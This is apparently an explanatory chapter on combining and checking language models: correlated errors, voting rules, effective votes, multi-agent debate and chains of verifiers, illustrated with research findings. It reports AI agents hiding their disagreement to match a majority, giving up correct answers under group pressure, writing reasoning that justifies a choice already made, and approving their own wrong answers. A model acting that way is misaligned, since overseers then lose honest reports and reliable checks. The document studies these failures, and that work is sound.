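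Shared documents can create a strong correlation between the misses of models whose own errors are independent. Suppose two models share a search tool that fails to find the decisive fact in 1% of hazardous cases, so both miss the hazard. In the remaining cases, each model independently misses 1%. Each model therefore misses about 2% of hazards, and both miss the same 1.01%, which gives a ρ of about 0.5. Replacing one model with a perfect one would lower the joint miss rate only to 1%, because the perfect model would still lack the fact. Giving the second model its own search tool, with the same failure rate but independent failures, would lower the joint miss rate to 0.04%. Shared input also explains why Yu and colleagues' planted errors did much more damage when every agent read them than when only one did.

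A designer cannot tell from ρ alone which kind of sharing causes the overlap. To find out, the designer can rerun the same hazardous cases, first changing one of the models while keeping its prompt, documents and tools, then keeping the original model and changing those inputs one at a time. If joint misses fall only when the second model gets its own search tool, the shared search tool was probably the main problem. If no change helps, the cases may be hard for every available model and tool, as when two separate search tools both fail on the same illegible letter.

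## Voting among several models

When several models judge the same case, the system needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The rule sets the balance between misses and false alarms. The improvement over a single model depends largely on how often the models are wrong on the same cases.

### Any alarm, a majority or all three

Suppose three reviewers screen prescriptions and err independently. Each misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases. The hospital could block a prescription if any reviewer objects, if at least two object, or only if all three do.

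If any alarm is enough, a hazard gets through only when all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. A harmless prescription gets through only when nobody objects, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Under majority rule, a hazard gets through when two or three reviewers miss it, which gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three must object, a single miss lets the hazard through, and the miss rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are hazardous:

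| Who must object | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Hazards missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer working alone | 10% | 5% | 10 | 495 |
| Any of the three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| A majority | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.8 | 72 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 27.1 | 1.2 |

Only the majority does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of error. It isn't always the best choice, because a miss and a false alarm rarely cost the same. If M and F are a rule's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and h is again the share of cases that are hazardous, then

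expected cost per case = h × M × (cost of a miss) + (1 − h) × F × (cost of a false alarm).

Blocking a prescription when any model objects, rather than when a majority do, catches 2.7 more hazards and blocks 1,340 more harmless prescriptions, or about 500 for each extra hazard caught. The switch is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible if the miss could kill someone and the false alarm takes a pharmacist two minutes. Requiring all three models to object is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. These thresholds depend on how common hazards are. If one prescription in ten were hazardous, blocking when any model objects would be the best rule once a miss was about 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

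Shared errors change the comparison. In an earlier example, reviewers caught every easy hazard but missed half of the hard ones, which made up a fifth of the total. Each reviewer still misses 10% of hazards, but the three rules now perform differently:

| Who must object | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, hard fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| A majority | 2.8% | 10% |
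| All three | 27.1% | 17.5% |

A majority vote of three is now no better than one reviewer, because on a hard case the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, just as each reviewer is. Blocking whenever any reviewer raises an alarm still removes three-quarters of the misses, but it leaves 25 times as many as it would if the reviewers' errors were independent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number k of voters choose between two answers. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows:

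P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2.

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k voters are right. If each voter is right 68% of the time, a majority vote is right 76% of the time with three voters, 87% with nine, and 97% with 25. If p is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

The models' errors have to be independent across the whole set of questions, not only on each question taken alone. Suppose every model is right 90% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on the hardest three in ten. A very large panel would get nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy would be about 70%, slightly below the 72% that each model averages alone.

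### The effective number of votes

A simple formula expresses how much information correlated voters carry. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The sum of k scores has a variance made up of k individual variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

The average of n independent votes has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

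effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The number of effective votes can be calculated with the design-effect formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for survey samples. With an error correlation (ρ) of 0.3, three models provide 1.9 effective votes, nine provide 2.6 and a hundred provide 3.3. The number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many models vote.

The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from case to case, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is wrong. In the example where a fifth of the cases are hard, ρ is 0.44 and the three reviewers have 1.6 effective votes, but their majority does no better than a single reviewer.

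### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors were in a panel of nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

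Kohli also estimated how accurate the vote would have been if judges with the same error patterns had erred independently. The gap was large on all four data sets:

| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
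| AlphaNLI (more plausible explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better of two AI answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Most of the judges added little. Panels of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes on the main test, and removing any one of six judges from the full panel raised its accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective votes to 1.94. With one exception, more elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one data set but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

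All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of these (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs on which the judges disagreed. A system that skipped further checks whenever the judges agreed would have accepted the 29 wrong unanimous answers. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement would have signaled a possible error.

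Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Such readings can't explain most of the correlation, though. On the pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and it did worst on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli picked that judge using the same answers that scored it, while a designer has to choose a model before seeing the results.

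### The all-wrong rate as a ceiling

A vote cannot select a correct answer that no member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to set a limit on any system that picks one of its members' answers, whether by voting, by sending each question to a suitable model, or by turning to a stronger model when a cheap one is unsure:

accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate.

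Such a system can therefore improve on its best member's accuracy by at most that member's error rate minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If the best model is wrong on 10% of questions and all the models are wrong on the same 6%, voting can add at most four percentage points. The limit doesn't apply to a system that can write a new answer after reading the models' answers.

In hazard screening, blocking a case when any reviewer raises an alarm reaches this limit for hazardous cases, because it misses only the hazards that every reviewer misses. But it also produces the false alarms calculated above.

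Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem, using 330 competition mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6%. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so choosing among their answers could solve at most 94.8%. Chen then used the correlations between pairs of models to estimate how often all of them would fail together. A statistical model with one common difficulty factor predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%.

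The prediction was accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated the all-wrong rate as the pool grew, as one would expect if every model fails a few problems for a common reason. The comparison rests on only 17 problems, so the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few faulty answer keys among the 17 would shrink the gap between the predicted and observed rates. This kind of statistical model requires the correlation between underlying difficulties. Using the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores is an easy mistake to make, and would have suggested a 32-fold gap instead of a gap of about 2.5-fold.

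The format of the questions also affects how often every model fails. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options from some of these questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. Five LLMs graded the answers, and the number of such failures ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many graders had to accept an answer. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference between formats. If 18 models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a group of models look much safer than it would be when the models have to write a diagnosis or spot a missing medicine.

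### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

An example with three fair coins shows why the rate at which all models are wrong cannot be calculated from pairs of models alone. Each coin stands for a model, with heads for a right answer and tails for a wrong one. The first two coins are tossed normally. The third is then placed so that the number of tails is always even in one version of the example and always odd in the other.

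| How the third coin falls | Equally likely results | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tails is even | HHH, HTT, THT, TTH | 0% | 75% |
| Number of tails is odd | HHT, HTH, THH, TTT | 25% | 25% |
| A normal toss | All eight combinations | 12.5% | 50% |

In every row, each coin lands tails half the time and any two coins land tails together a quarter of the time, as independent coins would. The pairwise correlation is therefore zero and the effective number of votes is three, yet the all-wrong rate ranges from 0% to 25%. Chen uses the first two cases to prove that pairwise correlation does not determine the all-wrong rate.

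In the last column, the panel that is never entirely wrong has the worst majority vote, because its models always err two at a time. A designer who blocks whenever any model raises an alarm would want the first panel, and one who follows the majority would want the second.

### When the best model beats the vote

An equal vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong model's. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared the accuracy of each trio's majority vote with that of its best member. On average, the majority vote was 2 points less accurate on an easier set of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder one.

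Variety helped when the models were similarly accurate. Three different models, whose errors correlated at 0.42, beat three answers from the single best model, whose errors correlated at 0.80, by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage was positive in all 60 ways of dividing up the sampled answers, but on mathematics it was only 2 points and uncertain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives another example of a vote that was less accurate than its best member. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%, and three other models also beat the vote. The vote was still well above the average member's score of about 75%. The paper does not report a vote among only the four strongest models, which would have been a fairer test of whether voting can help.

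The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and concludes that the group knows the answers. The figure is weak evidence for that, since 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Not all five questions that every model missed reveal a gap in legal knowledge, since one asked about a document that the models had not received and the researchers classed another as ambiguous.

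Even when a model in the panel gives the right answer, identifying that answer is hard. Chen tried four ways of predicting which of 15 models to trust on each question. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero. Another, which used an LLM to choose, sent every question to the same model.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without an error. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

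The researchers made a separate request for every move. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. It had to return one move and the new position. The system repeated the request until one answer had k more votes than any other, then included that answer's position in the next request.

Assume that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes favour the same alternative, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong one does. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

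pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With errors on one vote in a thousand, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, where p is the probability that a single vote is correct. A far longer puzzle would therefore need only slightly more votes per step.

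This was possible partly because the steps were tiny, which kept p high and made it easy to see whether two answers matched. Voting on longer stretches would have been much less efficient, because at 99.9% accuracy per move, only 37% of 1,000-move answers would be entirely right. The researchers also knew in advance how to divide the task and put the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out.

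Most important, errors rarely repeated. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. These mistakes were mostly slips, whereas small models asked to estimate obscure quantities kept making the same errors however often researchers repeated the question. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and a less strict version would have had more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

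Even here, the errors were not fully independent. One step needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. In two of the published answers to that step, the model chose the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate candidates and split the wrong vote. If the model were right only 40% of the time on a step, the right answer would win 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and only about 2% of the time with a lead of ten. One such step among a million would probably ruin the solution, and requiring a larger lead would make that more likely.

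Meyerson and colleagues also let models work out how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This extends the method beyond a supplied strategy, but only within arithmetic. In a hospital pipeline, repeated votes might remove occasional slips in copying a dose, but they would not recover the warfarin entry from a scanned letter that the model can't read, because every vote would omit it.

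### Discussion before the vote

None of the requests in the puzzle contained another request's answer, but in multi-agent debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own before a final vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that theorists have reached different conclusions about whether debate should help. Choi and colleagues modelled agents that treat one another's answers as evidence. In this model, if the agents are alike and nothing biases them towards the correct answer, their average chance of being right stays the same from round to round. Hu and colleagues showed that debate can be more accurate than a vote on the initial answers under other assumptions, including that a correct answer is present at the start.

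Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking time. In each test, three copies of the same small open model either debated a question for three rounds or reconsidered it for three rounds without seeing each other's answers. Debate raised accuracy over an initial vote by 1.2 points for two of the three models tested and by an uncertain 0.5 points for the third. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than separate reconsideration did.

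Longer debates removed nearly all of the agents' independence. On questions that had initially divided the three agents, their answers after twelve rounds counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, which corresponds to an error correlation of at least 0.9. Agents that reconsidered alone kept 1.70 to 2.10 effective votes. When a two-to-one split became unanimous after three rounds, the agents settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

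The written arguments may give a misleading picture of how this happens. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, just after the agents had read the others' messages and before they wrote any reasoning. One model already preferred the answer it would eventually give in 65% of these cases, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore seems to have justified a choice the model had already made. The content of the messages still mattered, since seeing another agent's reasoning moved the model's preference about twice as far as seeing the answer alone.

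In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) found that disagreement fell even faster among seven judges from seven providers, who decided whether computer programs were correct. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than a point. When judges changed their verdicts, they adopted the majority verdict they had just seen 96.3% of the time. At least one judge dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors before the debate, but on none after three rounds.

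Persuasion explained little of the rise in unanimity. A second look without any information about the other judges produced about 80% of it. Adding the other judges' bare verdicts brought this to 91.5%, and even randomly generated verdicts produced 69%. In Batra and colleagues' study, by contrast, only about 36% of divided groups became unanimous by reconsidering alone. The studies used different models and tasks, and Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because some verdicts were unreadable. The dropped programs had divided the judges much more often, so the remaining ones were unusually easy to agree on.

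The disagreement that debate removes is useful because it shows which decisions need another check. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a few software tests. This corrected the panel's decision on two programs before the debate but changed no decisions afterwards. Two decisions were still split four to three after the first round, but the tests changed neither, and after the second round no decision was that close. Two corrections are little evidence of benefit, but in any panel of seven, replacing one vote can change the decision only when the vote is four to three. Shu therefore recommends running such tests before the judges see one another's verdicts.

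Overruling the majority after a debate to recover a minority's correct answer is risky. *Minority Sentinel* (Shu, 2026) tested an LLM that read the whole debate and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its interventions were right, and it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A more cautious program, trained to intervene only on strong evidence, was right 81.2% of the time.

Group pressure can also make models abandon correct answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that 23 open models, when told that several others unanimously favoured a wrong answer, gave up their own correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions without options. Simply making models more resistant to group pressure is a poor remedy because they may also resist groups that are right.

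### When discussion brings out new evidence

Discussion is more useful when agents have different information. If only one of three agents has read the letter that mentions warfarin, a majority vote would probably discard its warning. In a discussion, that agent could show the others the letter.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with voting when some agents had received false information. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on an ethics test it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded others who would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat voting by up to 24 points for two of the models. Debate thus gives a group that starts out mostly wrong some chance to recover, but it can also spread an isolated error that a vote would have overruled.

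Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, derived a condition for such a recovery. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it states its own view, the open disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often they move towards the right answer than away from it. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents who are right by

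1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows if this exceeds 1, which requires c to be below a critical rate:

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate is about 0.55, so the group can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

The researchers tested this with nine LLMs on problems whose clues were divided among the agents. They estimated c by comparing each agent's public answer with the one it gave when told nobody would see it. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further c rose above the critical rate. Instructions to answer honestly reduced c, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers forced agents to always repeat the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. Forcing them to always state their own answer helped only one of four models, because the other three already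 gave the same answers in public as in private.

The pattern held on two of three further tests. On the third, which required several steps of reasoning from separate documents, open disagreement moved agents away from the right answer more often than towards it, so the critical rate was zero. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered, because it includes agents' answers but not the clues they share.

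Reasoning models gained less from discussion than GPT-4o mini did, and switching their reasoning off increased the gain. The reasoning models hid their disagreement less, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mainly shared clues that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini used shared evidence less well, but its groups more often shared all the decisive clues. Telling agents to speak up may therefore achieve little unless they also have to share evidence against their own answer.

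## Checkers placed one after another

A system can pass an answer through several checks in turn and release it only if all of them accept it, rather than putting it to a vote. As with the hospital's checker and pharmacist when both must approve a prescription, an error gets through only if every check misses it, but a single false alarm is enough to block a correct answer.

### Independent checks

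Suppose that a share w of a model's answers is wrong before any check. A check accepts a share α of the wrong answers, which is its false-accept rate, and a share t of the right ones. If the checks err independently, a wrong answer passes all k checks with probability αᵏ and a right answer with probability tᵏ. Among the released answers, the share that is wrong is then

wαᵏ / [wαᵏ + (1 − w)tᵏ].

For example, a series of checks might receive 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, with each check accepting 30% of the wrong answers that reach it and all of the right ones. The first check lets through 300 wrong answers, the second 90 and the fifth about 2.4. After five checks, 2.4 of roughly 1,002 released answers are wrong, or 0.24%. After ten checks, 0.0006% are wrong.

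### Why later checks catch less

Some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, which a check accepts only 10% of the time, while the other 250 look so plausible that it accepts them 90% of the time. The average false-accept rate is still 30%. The first check lets through 75 obvious mistakes and 225 plausible ones. The second accepts 7.5 + 202.5 = 210 of these 300, a false-accept rate of 70%. The third accepts 183 of the 210, or 87%. The later checks are as good as the first, but they accept a larger share of the errors they receive because earlier checks have removed most of the obvious ones.

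Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives the general formula. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, each case has its own failure rate, α, and errors are independent on any one case. A wrong answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of all errors that survive is the average of αᵏ. Anyone who assumes that errors are independent overall raises the average α to the power k, which gives too low a figure for two or more checks if α varies. In the example above, the average of α² is 21%, while the square of the average α is 9%.

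To get a smooth spread of difficulties, Han lets α follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. The average of α is then a/(a + b), and the verdicts of two checks on the same error have a correlation of ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). This is the same ρ as in the formula for the joint miss rate. Among the errors that have already passed j checks, the next check accepts a share of

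(a + j)/(a + b + j),

which rises towards 100% as j grows. In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong, the average false-accept rate is 30%, ρ is 0.3, and the checks accept every right answer. This gives a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63:

| Check | Share of remaining errors it accepts | Errors left, of 1,000 | Released answers that are wrong | The same, if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
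| 1st | 30% | 300 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2nd | 51% | 153 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3rd | 62% | 95 | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5th | 74% | 49 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10th | 86% | 18 | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

Assuming the checks are independent understates the share of wrong answers about 20-fold after five checks and 3,000-fold after ten. The system would need about 37 checks instead of five to bring the share down to 0.24%.

### Blind spots

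In that example, enough checks would eventually catch even the most plausible error. A blind spot is worse, because the checker almost never catches the errors in it, however often someone repeats the check. Suppose a share s of the errors lies in a complete blind spot, where α is 1. These errors pass every check, and after enough checks they are the only ones left. Even if the checks accept every right answer, the share of released answers that are wrong cannot fall below

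ws/(ws + 1 − w).

If half of the answers are wrong and a tenth of the errors lie in the blind spot, this minimum is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. If 1% of the errors lie there, it is 1.0%. The checks can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/s, where s is the share of errors in the blind spot, so a 10% blind spot limits the improvement to a factor of ten.

Estimating ρ takes little data. If a check accepts 30% of a set of known errors on one run and 15.3% on both of two runs, then ρ is (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The size of a blind spot is much harder to measure. An error that a check accepts 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing five runs in a row, so it looks much like an error that always passes. In one of Han's simulations, it was hardly possible to tell these two kinds apart with five verdicts per error, but it was possible with 50. Han also advises testing a checker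 on errors made by the model it will check, because it may be much better at finding other errors.

### When more checks do harm

Checks also reject right answers, and they reject some kinds, such as correct but unusual computer code, more often than others. Han therefore lets the acceptance rate of right answers vary as well. In this second example, the checks accept 67% of right answers on average and, as before, 30% of wrong ones:

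| Number of checks | Right answers released, of 1,000 | Wrong answers released, of 1,000 | Released answers that are right | The same, if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 330 | 95 | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% | Almost 100% |

Another check helps only if the right answers that reach it are more likely to pass than the wrong ones. At the fifth check, 75.0% of the remaining right answers pass, compared with 74.2% of the wrong ones, so the check barely helps. At the sixth, the figures are 76.5% and 77.7%, so the check removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. After many checks, the result depends on which group contains more answers that are almost certain to pass. Here it is the wrong answers, even though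 the average right answer is more than twice as likely to pass a check as the average wrong one.

Rare false rejections can have the same effect in a very long series. If each check in Han's first example rejected a random 5% of right answers, the 32nd check would be the first to do harm, because more than 95% of the errors that reached it would pass.

Even at the best point in the table, five checks reject 82% of the right answers. A system that keeps generating answers until one passes would need almost nine attempts for each answer it releases. Han suggests that with such retries, false rejections only add time. But the accepted answer has passed the same five checks, so if new attempts are no better than the first, its chance of being right is still 78.7%.

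Han has tested this theory only on synthetic data. In each experiment, a program simulated verdicts on 4,000 cases with known acceptance rates. A model fitted to eight verdicts per case predicted that 95.4% of released answers would be right after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. The method therefore works when its assumptions hold, but the simulations don't test whether real checkers satisfy them. For example, the method assumes that all checks have the same chance of accepting a given error, which fits repeated runs of one checker better than a series of different ones.

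### Models that check their own answers

Studies of real models suggest that many errors survive a check by the model that made them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models on questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 84% of their right answers, so their approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right. If half of the answers were wrong, about 54% of the accepted ones would be right.

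The researchers then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six models, without revealing which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's errors were. For all six models, the odds of accepting an error were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was their own. A model that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own. Models also favoured their own right answers, which explains part of the effect. The preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but this difference varied widely between models. Han cites a similar result from Tsui, who found that 14 open models left an average of 64.5% of their own errors uncorrected, although they caught the same errors when these came from outside.

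Hiding the first answer from the checker did not solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again from scratch, the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a follow-up analysis, only about 8% of the new answers were right. When the verdicts were used as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% after five rounds of checking and revising. Between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at that point, and the checker approved them.

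Agents that work in a computer's command line have better evidence, because they can run what they have built. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten such agents on 89 tasks. For each run, they located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the state of the computer at that moment and applied the official grader. They could then compare the result of the agent's own first check with the truth. The table gives three of the agents and the average of all ten:

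| Agent's model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right when the check found no error | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% | 79% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 52% | 57% |

The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions, so a failure to check was rarely the problem. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A pass was much less reliable, because so many solutions were wrong to begin with. Of the first solutions, 32% were right and 68% were wrong. The checks passed about 90% of the right ones and about 39% of the wrong ones, so by the formula for a single check, a solution that passed had a 52% chance of being right.

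The strongest models detected a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest did, but they fixed far more of the errors they found. Their detection rate was probably lower because stronger models avoid obvious mistakes, so the errors they do make are subtler. Han cites other research in which stronger models' errors were harder to detect.

The agent's continued work after its first solution raised average accuracy by 25 points. Only about 19 of those points came from repairing errors that the first check detected, so later checks probably caught some of the errors it missed. The percentages are approximate because three language models labelled the records of the runs, and the most accurate of them matched human labels in 87% of a small test set.

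Training can improve an agent's checking. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a first solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. Three models trained this way solved 10 to 17 percentage points more tasks than before, and 4 to 9 points more than versions trained on the stronger model's complete solutions, perhaps because those solutions contain few of the errors that the small model makes.

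### A fresh context

A check is only useful if the system can also repair the errors it finds. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, combine the two in one formula. Let e be the failure rate of a step and q the share of errors the checker would catch if it did not share their causes. With probability g, whatever caused the error also misleads the checker, so it catches only q(1 − g) of the errors. If a retry after a detected error fails with probability r, the failure rate becomes

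e × [1 − q(1 − g)(1 − r)].

With e = 10%, q = 80% and r = 10%, the check and retry lower the failure rate to 6.4% if g is 50%, and to 3.5% if g is 10%. At the average rates in Luo and colleagues' study, 61% for detection and 49% for repair, one round would leave about 70% of the errors. Perfect detection alone would reduce this to 51%, and perfect repair alone to 39%.

Running the check in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the model made the error, may lower g. Anchan and Sen call this plausible but not established. The models in the medical-image study judged their answers in new conversations and still accepted most of their errors, so a fresh context alone is not enough.

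A fresh context can also avoid the loss of accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found in long conversations. In a pilot test with gpt-oss-20b, Anchan and Sen added up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text to arithmetic problems. The arithmetic was almost as accurate as before, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. They call the harm from a long context the attention tax. Starting afresh avoids it but introduces what they call a handoff tax, because the summary passed to the new agent may leave something out.

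Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction already in the context adds about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate of the next step. Using a single agent for a ledger of L transactions therefore adds an average of 0.1 × L points for each handover it avoids. Each handover adds 2 points for lost information and 0.15 points for reading the summary. Passing every transaction to a new agent is better than using a single agent once 0.1 × L exceeds 2.15, which happens at 22 transactions. Giving each agent four or five transactions would be better still, because it requires fewer handovers. If a longer context didn't raise the failure rate, a single agent would always be best.

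These numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. From measurements of the two taxes, they predicted that splitting the work would be better from about 10 transactions upward. It was better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100), and the split system's success rate was within 9 points of the prediction each time. They didn't test whether a single agent does better below 10.

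### A narrower question and new evidence

A checker asked whether an answer is right has to solve the whole problem again. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first answers the original question again without seeing its earlier answer. It then writes a neutral question about the detail in the image that would decide between the two answers. In a new conversation, the model answers that question from the image alone. In another, it decides which of the two answers this observation supports, and it keeps its original approval only if the observation supports the original answer.

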